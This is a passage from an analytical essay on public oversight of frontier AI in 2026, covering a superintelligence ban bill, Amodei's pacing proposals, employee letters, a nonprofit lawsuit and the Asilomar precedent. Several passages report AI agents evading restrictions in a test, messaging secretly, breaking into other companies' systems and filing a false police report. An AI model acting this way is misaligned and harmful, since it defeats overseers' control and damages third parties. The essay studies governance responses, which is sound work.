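The penalties are far heavier than California's would have been. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the list of forbidden traits is so vague, a cautious engineer might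 reasonably stop research that the sponsors never meant to prohibit.

The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls as another means. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has a similar aim. However, the American ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined. PauseAI had asked company heads to pause only if everyone else did, and Forsberg's nuclear freeze would have bound both superpowers. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

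### How experts' warnings entered a bill

Sanders had already tried to slow AI down with the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which he introduced on 25 March 2026 after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

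The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with findings, the statement of reasons that often comes before the rules in an American bill. In them, Sanders quotes both of the Future of Life Institute's appeals, the open letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. If Congress passed the bill, sentences that a campaigning organisation had circulated for signature would become part of a federal statute.

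The rules that follow ask for something rather different from either appeal:

| Text | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months had passed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it |
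| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress passed laws on safety, jobs, shared wealth and local effects, and expressly ended the moratorium |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | No end |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Developing advanced AI | A new department was fully staffed and had set rules |

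In the passage that Sanders quotes, the letter's signatories ask whether we should automate away all jobs and risk losing control of civilisation, and say that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They then ask the laboratories to pause voluntarily and governments to step in only if that fails. Sanders went straight to government action, which arguably fits the quoted sentence better than a voluntary pause does. The first signatory he names, Elon Musk, is himself an unelected tech leader.

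The findings also list ten statements or facts under the heading of warnings about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out" fits that heading, but several others are business plans or forecasts. Jeff Bezos is included for reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, and Mark Zuckerberg for building a data centre the size of Manhattan in Louisiana. Sanders gives the person's fortune in dollars for five of the ten.

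Garibay-Petersen and colleagues complained that appeals to humanity give people no division to organise around. Sanders combined such appeals with a division between billionaires and everyone who works for a living. His conditions for ending the moratorium follow from that division. Congress would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shared in the companies' wealth. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would have to provide union jobs.

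Some of this came from local residents. In the March press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight". His office counted more than 100 local communities that had already enacted moratoriums on data centres and 12 states considering one. Residents had begun to reject data centres because of noise, water and electricity bills, and Sanders combined their objections with the specialists' fear of extinction. This is the clearest case so far of the public adding its own concerns to a problem before it reached Congress.

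The findings are weaker as argument, because they show that famous people have given warnings but not that the warnings are right. The staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee relied on the same kind of authority in 2024. Sanders also quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as favouring a slowdown if other countries slowed down too, but his own moratorium doesn't include that condition. He tries to address this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which might delay those countries but would not secure their agreement.

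### Consensus and buy-in

The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Of these texts, only this one makes public support a separate condition, but it does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

Governments set up a panel to report what researchers agree on about climate change. The statement names no equivalent for superintelligence, and a panel would be harder to assemble. Many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for companies that would profit from building superintelligence, while prominent outsiders have already signed in favour of a ban. Whoever chose the members would therefore largely determine the panel's conclusion. "Broad" could also mean two-thirds of researchers or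 nearly all of them.

The second condition seems to give the public a real veto. Even if every scientist agreed that a company could build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly, the public could still refuse because people did not want to live without paid work, or did not want those owners to have that much power. Whether to refuse is a practical question in Habermas's sense, and no laboratory result would settle it. The public could not permit superintelligence while scientists thought it unsafe, which seems reasonable because public approval would not make the machine controllable.

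A public veto would require a vote, however, and the United States has no national referendum. If a survey were enough, the four polls on SB 1047 suggest that a company could get the answer it wanted by choosing the wording. The institute's own poll included the option of a prohibition until scientists agreed, but did not make the public's consent a condition. "Buy-in" is also an odd word for a democratic decision, because managers seek it from staff for a plan they have already made. That brings it close to acclamation. A public consulted only after a company had built the data centres, hired the staff and won over the scientists would be under heavy pressure to agree.

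Sanders's March bill contains a narrower but firmer version. After the moratorium, no one could build or upgrade an AI data centre unless the affected communities were "empowered to approve or reject" it. The bill does not specify whether a town meeting or an elected council would decide, but it does specify who holds the veto and what it applies to. The statement leaves both undefined for humanity as a whole.

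By September the proposed ban was permanent, and both of the statement's conditions for lifting it were gone. Sanders was now asking for more than Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had in the statement he had quoted six months before. A later Congress could still repeal the law by the usual procedure, without any finding that scientists agreed or that the public had bought in. Leaving the decision to Congress is a better answer to the question of who decides than the statement's, since voters can dismiss a Congress. But a bare House majority, enough senators to overcome a filibuster and a willing president could then lift the ban against scientific advice.

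### Support, objections and a milder bill

Recent events supported the sponsors' case. In July, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during a test, exchanged messages in secret and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to Sanders's office. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also carried out break-ins. Sanders and Casar also quoted promises by all three companies to halt or pause development if safety fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current systems, but that is a more direct argument for outside supervision than for a permanent ban on a system that nobody has built.

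Some employees of AI companies supported the bill under their own names. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which stops short of endorsing a permanent one.

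Concern about AI crosses party lines more clearly than support for the bill does. In September Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. Sanders and Bannon both oppose new data centres. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill under which the government would have tested advanced AI systems. According to the text on congress.wiki, officials would also have proposed ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. But Sanders and Casar are both on the left of American politics, and Fortune thought their bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before they published it, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

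The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected within hours of the announcement. It argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, that many of the worst dangers remained speculative, and that China would carry on regardless (ITIF 2026). The first argument is about ends and deserves an answer, since a delay could also mean that people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured. Casar replied in effect that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. But with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the pause would stop work on most of the systems expected to produce them.

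The objection about China is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a short pause. Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If he was right, the country could delay for a while without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. ITIF added that American restraint would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. That is true if another country soon builds the same system, but ITIF overlooks the possibility of using the time to negotiate.

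Criticism from people who share the sponsors' worries is more damaging. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because its ban was permanent and unilateral. He wanted an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023, and could accept a pause of several years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

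On the day of the announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much more measured proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidance on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely.

That bill has sponsors from both parties and gives an agency full of engineers a realistic task. It also comes close to the technocratic model, because specialists would work out what counts as safe, companies would choose whether to comply, and no legislator would have to say how much risk is acceptable or whether some systems should not exist. Guidance on deployment might not have covered the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. Good standards could still prevent accidents, and a mandatory regime would need them too.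 But a company under pressure from competitors can ignore voluntary standards, and Casar argued that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

### Opening one choice and closing another

The Sanders–Casar bill opens more to political decision than SB 1047, which was written on the assumption that companies would build more powerful models. Legislators would have to vote on whether to allow superintelligence, which boards and investors have so far decided by competing to build it. But a permanent ban would also take a choice away from patients who would accept some danger for the chance of a cure, and from people who simply want to see what such a machine could do. Every prohibition does this to somebody. Habermas asked that people be able to argue about their options and reconsider, not that every option stay open, and legislators could still repeal the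 ban.

How the sponsors argue for the ban therefore matters as much as its duration. Sanders treated the question as one that any citizen can answer when he told the Associated Press, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" But when he introduced the bill, he also said, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." Scientists are much less united than that, and even if they all agreed, it would not follow that a permanent ban was the right response. Appealing to scientists in this way makes the decision sound already settled, which is what critics accuse AI safety advocates of doing.

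The September bill leaves less room for the public's own account of the problem than the March bill did. The sponsors' summary contains nothing equivalent to the March conditions about jobs, electricity bills and local consent. In June, Sanders put part of the economic argument into a separate bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. That leaves a list of dangerous capabilities that specialists would have to identify. A board of AI experts would advise the department, and the summary reserves no place for workers, patients or people living near data centres. The state would make the decision instead of companies, and citizens would take part mainly by electing the people who appoint the officials.

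The public exchange of reasons was respectable for such a new bill. Think tanks, scientists and journalists raised specific objections within days. The sponsors narrowed the central definition between the announcement and the published text, though it is unclear whether critics prompted the change. The published text still includes the vague list of precursor traits, and a committee hearing would be the normal place to examine it.

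So far the bill has had influence but no legal effect. Sanders wants it to shape elections, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Casar has begun to plan for the next Congress. In a November interview, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and said he thought Republicans might support it. The day before he first posted the demand, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

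A narrower bill would have a better chance of passing and would aim at something that is already happening. It would also need to define the term, which Reason found only once in the present bill, with no explanation. Although most people can say whether they want machines that outthink them, far fewer could say how much of a company's research its own models may do before the law should intervene. Legislators would probably ask specialists for the number.

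## Calls for public oversight of the laboratories

In June 2024, two years before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, current and former staff of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for outside checks on their employers. They described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction, and hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could provide enough guidance to reduce these risks.

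People outside the companies knew too little to give such guidance. The signatories wrote that, as long as no government effectively oversaw the companies, employees were among the few who could hold them accountable to the public. But confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks did not yet fall under any law.

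They therefore asked the companies to accept four principles. Companies would drop agreements that forbade criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, let staff take concerns to regulators and the public, and not punish anyone who published confidential information after other channels had failed. Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that nobody would then have to trust a company to handle a concern on its own. OpenAI had just responded to worries about its safety policies by setting up a committee itself and including many of its own directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

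All four principles depended on the companies' consent. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have made parts of them compulsory in California, including for reports of risks that involved no illegal conduct. Even then, the public would have learned more about the companies' decisions but gained no power over them.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers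 urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

The website lists 1,171 signatories, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a slightly higher figure. In 2024, employees had wanted protection from their bosses, but this time some of the bosses signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an endorsement from OpenAI as a company. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have had many reasons, but some employees were apparently still uneasy about speaking publicly, even in support of something their own executives had signed.

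Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies would ask a government to help restrain them. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and the danger remains because those competitors continue. Each company may therefore keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

This resembles the objective necessities that Habermas criticised in 1968, except that the pressure on each company is real. The signatories were asking for a way to slow every company at once. If governments had one, nobody could honestly say that the pace was beyond anyone's control, and people could argue about how fast they wanted AI to develop and make a political choice.

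They did not say who should make that choice. They wrote that "society at large" may need time, but made their only request to the US government. In his comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. An Anthropic employee who described himself as a foreign national considered American support "existential" for the liberties of the free world. He may be right, but people outside the United States would be relying on a government they cannot vote out.

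### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted to slow down, although he thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous system might behave, so researchers could not have made good use of the extra time, whereas current models could teach them a great deal. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in OpenAI's test might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

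Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

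On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports them largely in Amodei's own words. The table lists the power to block a model separately from the tests that would inform its use, and adds what Amodei wrote about liability.

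| Proposal | Who would judge |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally | The company first; evaluators or regulators would see sensitive details |
| Compulsory tests for dangers from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to national security | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license |
| Power to block a release, internal use or training | Government officials, under a defined procedure |
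| Evaluators inside each company | Outside specialists with roughly an employee's access |
| A waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next one | Legislators would set the period; somebody would have to decide which models count |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | A qualified agency |
| Liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care | Courts, after the harm |

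The power to block training goes furthest. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, compares it to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei wanted a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a procedure could allow public participation. American agencies usually have to publish a draft of any binding rule and respond to public comments. If that applied here, a teachers' union could argue that a threshold ignored harm to children. But the union might never see the thresholds if the agency classified them on national security grounds.

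The legally required waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary period of 14 days, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research. It also postponed training its next model from November to at least January. Parekh reports that Amodei called such measures experiments and did not commit to them permanently. A company can end an experiment when a competitor catches up, which is a good argument for Amodei's view that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

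On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published one calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. It seems the companies would judge one another under their plan.

The evaluators are the weakest part of Amodei's plan, for reasons Karpf (2026) gave in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors get results only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it paid evaluators as much, they would depend on the company they were checking, and if somebody else paid them a fifth of that,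 they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic.

The November plan meets the objection about legal force, at least in principle, since the law would require evaluators at every frontier company. It does not solve the problem of pay, but banking offers a partial solution. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, charges banks fees to pay its own examiners. AI evaluators could work for an agency on the same terms, so that no company could dismiss them, though some would still leave for much higher salaries.

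### Anthropic's draft bill and the charge of regulatory capture

On 16 October, between the two essays, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which allowed the public to compare it with Amodei's position. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

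"Imminent" is a demanding standard for a model that is still in training. If a building inspector had to prove that a bridge was about to fall before closing it, most unsafe bridges would stay open. Requiring a court's approval protects a company from a vindictive government, but a company can get much of the same protection by appealing to a court after an agency has acted. The important difference is that requiring approval first lets the model keep running while the court decides.

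Six weeks later, Amodei's outline differed from the draft on all three points. The government would license outside testers, officials could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk, and federal law would mainly set a minimum that most state laws could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage on state laws and strongly agrees with it, though he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". The critics may have changed the company's mind, although Amodei had already opposed a federal override in 2025. Because his outline is an essay and not legislation, the next version of Anthropic's bill will be better evidence of what the company wants.

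David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. Dario Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

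The part of the charge about competitors is fairly weak, because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not need a team of evaluators. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have more reason to complain. Anthropic's willingness to bear costs is not conclusive evidence of good faith either, since its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the waiting period.

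Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere, makes a better argument about regulatory capture. He objects that Anthropic wants the government to impose practices the company already follows, which would give it an advantage. He wants regulators to act more aggressively and the industry to have less influence over the rules. Sacks, by contrast, advises a president who has encouraged the companies to police themselves, which would leave them with even more control than a captured regulator would. The risk of capture is a reason to have people other than Anthropic write the law, rather than to have no law.

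Elected officials have also called for stronger protection. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called the recent hacking incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their support makes it hard to dismiss oversight as an idea that serves only Anthropic, though it does not show that Amodei's version is right.

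### How the companies describe responsibility

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) offer more systematic evidence of what companies mean when they promise to act responsibly. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 75 documents: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. They studied these using critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how language makes some people's authority seem natural. Two of them developed the categories together, and one applied them to the whole collection.

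De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. In the documents they studied, the companies assigned responsibility to almost everybody. They promised to test their own models, asked governments for guidance, invited researchers to collaborate, and expected users not to trust a chatbot too much. Google wrote that companies were "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but advised governments to be cautious about changing the rules on liability. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. De and colleagues found the documents unclear about who would face consequences if a model hurt someone.

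This matters for oversight because people who are harmed need to know whom to complain to. If the user, the developer and the government all share responsibility, each can point to the others. However, the study is an interpretation of companies' public writing and cannot show how they behave. A search for words like "responsibility" will also favour pages on which companies describe their good intentions. Contracts or court filings might show more clearly who pays.

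The study includes only documents collected by July 2025, so it does not cover Amodei's essays. His November position is more definite than those in the study's documents. He wrote that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them. Such liability would also give ordinary people a part in judging the companies, since juries decide many American injury cases. A jury could find a company careless even if every evaluator had approved the model. But it could do so only after somebody had been hurt, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

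### The November lawsuit

The groups that went to court on 12 November wanted a judge to act before such harm occurred. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the four plaintiffs: Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

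Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because the section covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, for example by arguing that a company broke a computer crime law in the course of business. "Unfair" is broader and can cover a practice that no other law forbids. A court can order a company to stop the practice or return money, but cannot award damages under this law.

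The plaintiffs describe AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the executives' warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. When the blog published this the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

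To sue under this law, the plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, a requirement California voters imposed on private parties in a 2004 ballot measure. A general fear of extinction is not enough. Organisations may be able to point to staff time they spent responding to a harmful practice, which the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association.

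Whether the suit expands public decision-making or bypasses it depends on which claims the judge would have to decide. If the question is whether a company broke the law when its agents entered somebody else's computers, the judge would be applying a rule made by elected legislators. The companies would have to answer the plaintiffs' evidence with their own, and the plaintiffs might obtain internal documents that no journalist has seen. Unlike a petition, the suit would then have allowed four nonprofits to force some of the world's richest companies to give reasons.

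Whether anybody should develop superintelligence is a different question. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas gives courts the task of applying norms that legislatures have justified, and he warns against judges who weigh a society's values in the legislature's place. If a San Francisco judge declared the development of superintelligence "unfair", one official would have settled the matter for the whole country before Congress had debated the Sanders–Casar bill. There would probably be no jury, because California courts leave claims under this law to judges. People hoping for a cure from a future model would not be parties to the case.

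Legislators could still reverse the result, because the suit rests on an ordinary statute that California could amend or Congress could override. The suit would be a poor substitute for a public decision, but it could lead to one. If the plaintiffs won, the companies would immediately demand a new law, and legislators might then have to debate a question they had avoided.

It could also discourage companies from being candid. An executive who says in public that AI could kill everyone gives future plaintiffs a statement to quote against the company. In 2024, the employees wanted staff to speak more freely about risks, but company lawyers may now advise them to say less. A judge could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what the models did than to what executives feared.

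### Oversight by the state, by experts and by citizens

People who demand "public oversight" may want it done by officials, specialists or citizens, and that choice affects who decides. Amodei's November plan would give the state the strongest powers. If Congress adopted it, officials whom voters can indirectly replace could stop a company from training a model, so the plan does well at opening the decision to the public. The July letter asks only for the means to slow down, and the 2024 letter only for the freedom to warn. The plaintiffs want the most, a halt that would begin as soon as a judge ordered it.

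Experts would still decide most of what the officials looked for. The proposed tests cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. An evaluator could work honestly inside a company for years without asking whether its products put people out of work, because that isn't part of the job. Better-paid and more independent evaluators would be more reliable about the listed dangers, but they would have no more right than anyone else to decide what belongs on the list. In the lawsuit, lawyers and the organisations that hired them define the dangers, though one of those organisations shares a name with the campaign that collected people's complaints about jobs and electricity bills.

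The exchange of reasons has been fairly good, partly because the leak exposed a private draft to public criticism. Karpf, Mowshowitz and the safety advocates all made objections that a legislator could turn into amendments, and Amodei's later outline was closer to what the advocates wanted. But nearly all the participants were specialists, executives or professional campaigners. The more than a thousand signatures on the July letter show that many people with inside knowledge share the concern, but they add little else to the argument.

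None of the demands had produced a binding rule by early December. The November elections made legislation more likely because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Senate Democrats have said that AI will be a top priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed. Until a law passes, Anthropic can remove its evaluators whenever it wants.

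Citizens would have the smallest role under any of these plans, and secrecy would limit it further. A company may use a new model internally for months before the public hears of it. During a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, evaluators could test such a model and officials could forbid its use, but the public could not debate it without knowing it existed. Legislators could require companies to announce when a waiting period begins and publish a summary of the risk assessment, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Amodei wrote in September that a slower pace would allow more time for public deliberation, and these disclosures would help inform it.

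## Whether mobilising people around risks that experts defined is democratisation

Hardly any of the people who marched in London in February or walked out of classes in October had worked out for themselves that an AI system might escape human control. They had heard it from specialists, directly or through the press. On Habermas's view, that alone can't make a movement undemocratic, because he counted the protests against nuclear power as a gain for democracy even though few of those protesters had measured radiation themselves.

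### Issues that came from the periphery

Chapter 8 of *Between Facts and Norms* lists issues that entered politics from outside, including the nuclear arms race, the risks of nuclear energy, scientific experiments such as genetic engineering, environmental damage, poverty in the Third World, feminism and immigration. Habermas writes that intellectuals, concerned citizens, radical professionals and self-proclaimed advocates first raised nearly all of these issues, rather than governments or large organisations. Ryan (1999) finds this list persuasive in *Discourse, Democracy (and Socialism?)*, a socialist reading of Habermas's book that disputes its acceptance of the market.

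Habermas also describes how such issues spread from their first advocates to newspapers, associations and universities, and then to social movements, which dramatise them until the mass media take them up. Sometimes it takes spectacular actions, mass protests and incessant campaigning before a party, a court or a parliament gives them formal attention. He came to defend some law-breaking for such purposes. According to civilresistance.info's summary of a 1985 essay, he argued that civil disobedience can help to uphold democratic principles.

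Fear of superintelligence took much the same route, from web forums and Nick Bostrom's book to open letters, newspapers, marches and Sanders's bill in the Senate. Experts also defined the risks of nuclear energy and genetic engineering, since nobody can see or smell a radiation leak. Habermas included both in his list, which is good evidence that he thought citizens could legitimately take up a danger that specialists had described to them.

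AI fits the list less well in one respect, because some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of the largest companies. In his 2006 lecture, Habermas gave people in that position a different role. They present the state with what they call "functional imperatives" and can threaten it with failures such as a flight of capital or a brain drain. The California Chamber of Commerce did this when it told voters in a survey that companies might leave the state. An executive who warns of extinction is doing something odder, because the executive's own product would cause the disaster. The companies did not originate this warning, which others had given long before, but the public can't treat it as simply a message from outsiders.

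Habermas's reason for trusting the periphery also gives AI safety advocates only partial support. He thought citizens and their associations notice new problems sooner than ministries do, because the public sphere reaches into private life, where people feel it when a hospital or an employer fails them. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator notices a problem in this way, but researchers who estimate the probability of extinction, and people who read their estimates, do not learn of that risk from their own private lives.

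The same chapter borrows a classification of campaigns from the political scientists Roger Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross. Under "inside access", officials and organised interests deal with a matter among themselves and keep the public out. Under "mobilisation", politicians start the process but need public support to complete it. Under "outside initiative", groups outside government force politicians to respond. Anthropic's confidential draft bill was inside access until Politico published it. Wiener and Sanders were mobilising, while PauseAI's protests were an outside initiative. Habermas expected outside initiatives to succeed mainly when people perceive a crisis. That is consistent with September 2026, when alarming news brought PauseAI far more sign-ups than its own organising had.

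Habermas (2022), in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, calls civil society a kind of early warning system for policymakers, one that works only if civil society produces people who can organise public attention. Trenz (2023), in *The theory of the public sphere as a cognitive theory*, adds that people can signal a shared problem even when no authority yet exists that could solve it. This matters for AI because the international agency that PauseAI wants does not exist, and somebody has to argue for it before any government will help create it.

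By the standard of Habermas's later work, mobilising people around risks that experts defined comes close to democratisation. Campaigners took a danger discussed in specialists' forums to legislatures, and he did not require them to have discovered it themselves. The argument against calling this democratisation starts from what can happen to an issue after it reaches a legislature.

### How the debate on genetic engineering narrowed

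In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, people had argued at the start of the 1970s about how far anyone should go in engineering human nature. In the two years after Asilomar, the history reports, the American debate turned to whether modified germs might escape and cause an epidemic, and how the government should regulate the laboratories.

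People were discussing a narrower danger, but their dispute over who should decide had grown to include public involvement and how independent scientists should be. A campaign can therefore open a decision to the public while restricting its subject. Something similar would happen with AI if legislators debated only whether a company could keep a superintelligence under control, and not whether people want one.

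At least one citizen used the experts' own words to ask for a wider discussion than they had planned. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg that the biologist James Watson and others had themselves warned that the public should start discussing the moral, ethical, legal and political implications of genetic engineering. Quade, who knew about the subject from experts, wanted answers from the conference.

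The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976, when it halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom did such research, to look into it. After months of testimony from scientists on both sides, the board recommended that the work go ahead with more precautions than the federal guidelines required, and the council made these precautions law in 1977. The residents took the description of the danger from scientists but decided for themselves how much of it to accept. They did not return to the engineering of human beings, because the council had asked them only about risks to public health in the city. Elected councillors set that limit and could have asked a broader question.

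### Learning about dangers from experts

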